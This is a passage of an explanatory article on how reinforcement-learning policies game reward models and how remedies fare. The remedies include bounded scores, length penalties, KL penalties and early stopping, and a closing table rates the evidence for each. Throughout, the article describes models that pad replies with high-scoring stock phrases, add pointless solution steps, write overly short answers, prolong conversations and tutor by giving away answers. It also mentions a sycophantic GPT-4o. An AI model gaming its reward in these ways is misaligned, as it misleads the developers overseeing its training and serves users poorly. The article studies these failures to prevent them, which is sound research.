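Padding earns a model more rewards, while stock phrases raise a single score. Fu and colleagues address the second problem by applying a sigmoid to the reward model's score. Without the sigmoid, their model learned to fill replies with words that the reward model scored highly. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote of "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae".

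A reply that scores the same as the reference reply gets a reward of 0.5, one that is 1 point ahead gets 0.73, and one that is 3 points ahead gets 0.95. A phrase that adds 1 raw point therefore raises the reward by 0.23 if the reply was level with the reference, but by only 0.03 if it was already 3 points ahead. The reward starts to flatten roughly where the reward model becomes unreliable. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preference for the policy's replies tracked an independent judge's until it reached about 0.8, and then the two diverged.

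A cap on the reward has to be fixed to work. One of the alternatives tested limits scores to within one standard deviation of their running average. As the policy finds replies that score higher, the average rises, and so does the cap. The model trained this way won none of its comparisons with the model it started from, whereas a low fixed cap did reduce the gaming.

The sigmoid reduces the reward for a phrase but never reverses it, because a higher raw score always gives a higher bounded score. GRPO can also undo much of the reduction, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences. This may partly explain why Fu and colleagues saw a smaller effect with GRPO, although they emphasise that GRPO has no critic for extreme rewards to destabilise. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, its win rate against its starting point fell from about 68 to 52 percent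 with raw scores but ended near 62 percent with the sigmoid.

The large gap in win rates in their main experiment was measured at the end of training, after the model trained on raw scores had collapsed. They acknowledge that the sigmoid did little to improve the best version from each run. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer. These results concern single replies. If a trainer gave a bounded score after every turn and summed the scores, ten mediocre turns at 0.5 would add up to 5, so bounding each score wouldn't stop a chatbot from prolonging the conversation.

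### Charging for length

A developer who wants shorter conversations could subtract a penalty for length from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to set because it depends on the user model's accuracy. In the example where the user model is 90 percent accurate, the level reward at a weight of 9 gives 3.6 for an idle exchange, so a penalty of 3.6 would cancel it. If accuracy is only 60 percent, the idle exchange earns 0.9 and the same penalty leaves a net reward of −2.7, which pushes the chatbot to end the conversation when the user model is least accurate.

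Gao and colleagues tested two simple corrections by comparing correct solutions with padded copies. When they applied a penalty for each step, some padded copies still scored higher than the originals. Some also scored higher when the researchers divided the rewards by the number of steps and repeated the final sentence often enough. Dividing works only if the padding scores no higher than the average of the other steps.

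More elaborate length penalties come from research on reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens about an easy problem. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, first tried cutting off a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 8,192 tokens during training and counting unfinished answers as wrong. Average length over four mathematics benchmarks fell from 10,177 tokens to 2,915, while accuracy fell only from 56.9 to 55.3 percent. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy fell to 49.4 percent. It fell most on the hardest benchmark, from 28.9 to 19.2 percent, because those problems needed longer answers.

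Some trainers instead reward answers for being shorter than others in the same group, and models have gamed this reward by writing answers that are too short. In one such run, Liu and colleagues saw the total reward rise while accuracy in training initially fell. Because the reward depends only on relative length, it keeps favoring shorter answers even when all the answers are already short. In one formula, the shortest correct answer gains 0.5 and the longest loses 0.5. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens therefore gains 0.5 in a group that ranges from 2,000 to 2,200 tokens, and a correct answer of 200 tokens gains just as much in a group that ranges from 200 to 220.

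Liu and colleagues replaced the comparison with a target length. A correct answer earns 1, plus 0.5 if it is shorter than the target, and a wrong answer gets no bonus for being short. Shortening an answer further once it is below the target adds no reward. They then varied the target with the problem's difficulty and adjusted it during training. On the hardest benchmark, this adaptive approach raised accuracy by 6.1 points and cut token use by 63 percent.

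This method depends on a reliable test of correctness to decide which replies get the bonus, and many chatbots have no such test. A reward model trained to ignore length isn't a safe substitute. Fu and colleagues tried one that learns separate scores for length and quality and uses only the quality score. The policy trained with it wrote replies four times as long as the starting model's, the longest of all the methods they compared.

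A conversation's length depends on both the length of each reply and the number of replies, and penalizing one can increase the other. Eduardo, the mathematics tutor, lost reward only for long replies, and its dialogues came to contain more replies. Penalizing each reply instead increases the advantage of stating the answer immediately. In the earlier example, a tutor that states the answer in its first reply gets 1.00, and one that guides the student through five replies gets 0.75. If each tutor loses 0.05 per reply, the totals are 0.95 and 0.50, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.45. A developer who penalizes each reply therefore needs stronger safeguards against the tutor giving away the answer.

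Discounting is a gentler way to penalize length, though Yang and colleagues note that researchers have hardly explored it for language models. It also encourages tutoring chatbots to tell students the answer, since doing so brings the reward sooner.

### Limiting drift and choosing when to stop

Two common precautions limit how far the policy can go in pursuing reward, without changing how the reward model scores responses. One is the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Fu and colleagues found that raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores and improved the win rate, as expected if the extra reward had come from gaming.

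A KL penalty with the same weight of 0.1 didn't stop the mathematics models of Gao and colleagues from writing pointless steps. At that weight, 146 points of reward can offset the penalty on 1,460 nats of drift, which is enough to make about 1,000 tokens four times as likely as they were. A KL penalty can restrain a policy when gaming adds a little reward to each reply, but it works poorly when the policy can keep adding rewards.

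The other precaution is to save the policy at intervals and keep the version that does best on a separate measure of quality. The right moment to stop varies widely. When trained on raw scores, Fu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter model began to game the reward after about 10,000 steps, while the nine-billion-parameter model from the same family began after about 1,500, and its win rate later fell to zero. In both cases, a developer watching only the reward would have seen it still rising when the gaming began. With the sigmoid, the reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so a developer could use the plateau as a signal to stop without running repeated outside tests.

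The separate measure has to detect the failure in question. OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o relied partly on the same kind of user ratings as the training. A general quality rating can also miss failures. When Kang and colleagues tested thirteen models, 36 percent of the conversations that a judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for reaching the goal failed the researchers' checks. Selection is also limited to the policies that training has produced. If the reward favours telling students the answer from the start, the best saved version may be an early one that hasn't learned much else.

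### Which remedy fits which failure

The table includes remedies from the earlier experiments and rates the evidence that each one works against a particular failure. "Moderate" means a comparison in training showed a clear effect, usually with simulated users or a language model as the judge. None of the experiments described so far provides strong evidence for these remedies from a randomised test on real users.

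| Failure | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer conversations | Differential reward with a final potential of zero | Strong mathematical argument. Weak experimental evidence: Kang and colleagues found a small gain in success and didn't report length. |
| Longer conversations | Clipping or differencing the rewards | Moderate for padded mathematics solutions, from Gao and colleagues. Wan and colleagues saw shorter conversations with differential log accuracy than with plain accuracy, but changed two things at once. |
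| Longer conversations | Charge for length | Moderate for single mathematics answers, from Liu and colleagues. None of these experiments isolated a charge for each turn of a conversation. |
| Repeated phrases | Penalties that change during training | Moderate. Baldo and colleagues improved quality in counselling and story writing. |
| Repeated phrases | Bounded reward-model score | Moderate for preventing collapse in single replies, from Fu and colleagues, who didn't count stock phrases across conversations. |
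| Repeated phrases | KL penalty or early stopping | Moderate for limiting the damage. The reward model still favours the phrase. |
| Steering the user | Grounded reward | Moderate in simulation, from Wan and colleagues. It requires a label for the user's type that the chatbot can't influence. |
| Steering the user | Final potential of zero with an ungrounded reward | Mathematical argument only. None of these experiments tested it. |
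| Handing over answers | Penalty or pass-or-fail gate | Moderate in simulation. Large reductions for Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and for Macina and colleagues, mostly from single training runs. |
| Handing over answers | Unseen problem and masked conversation | Moderate when combined with gates. Without the gates, Macina and colleagues still found handover in 61 percent of dialogues. |
| Handing over answers | Potential-based shaping | The theorem rules it out as a remedy, because it preserves the advantage of telling. |
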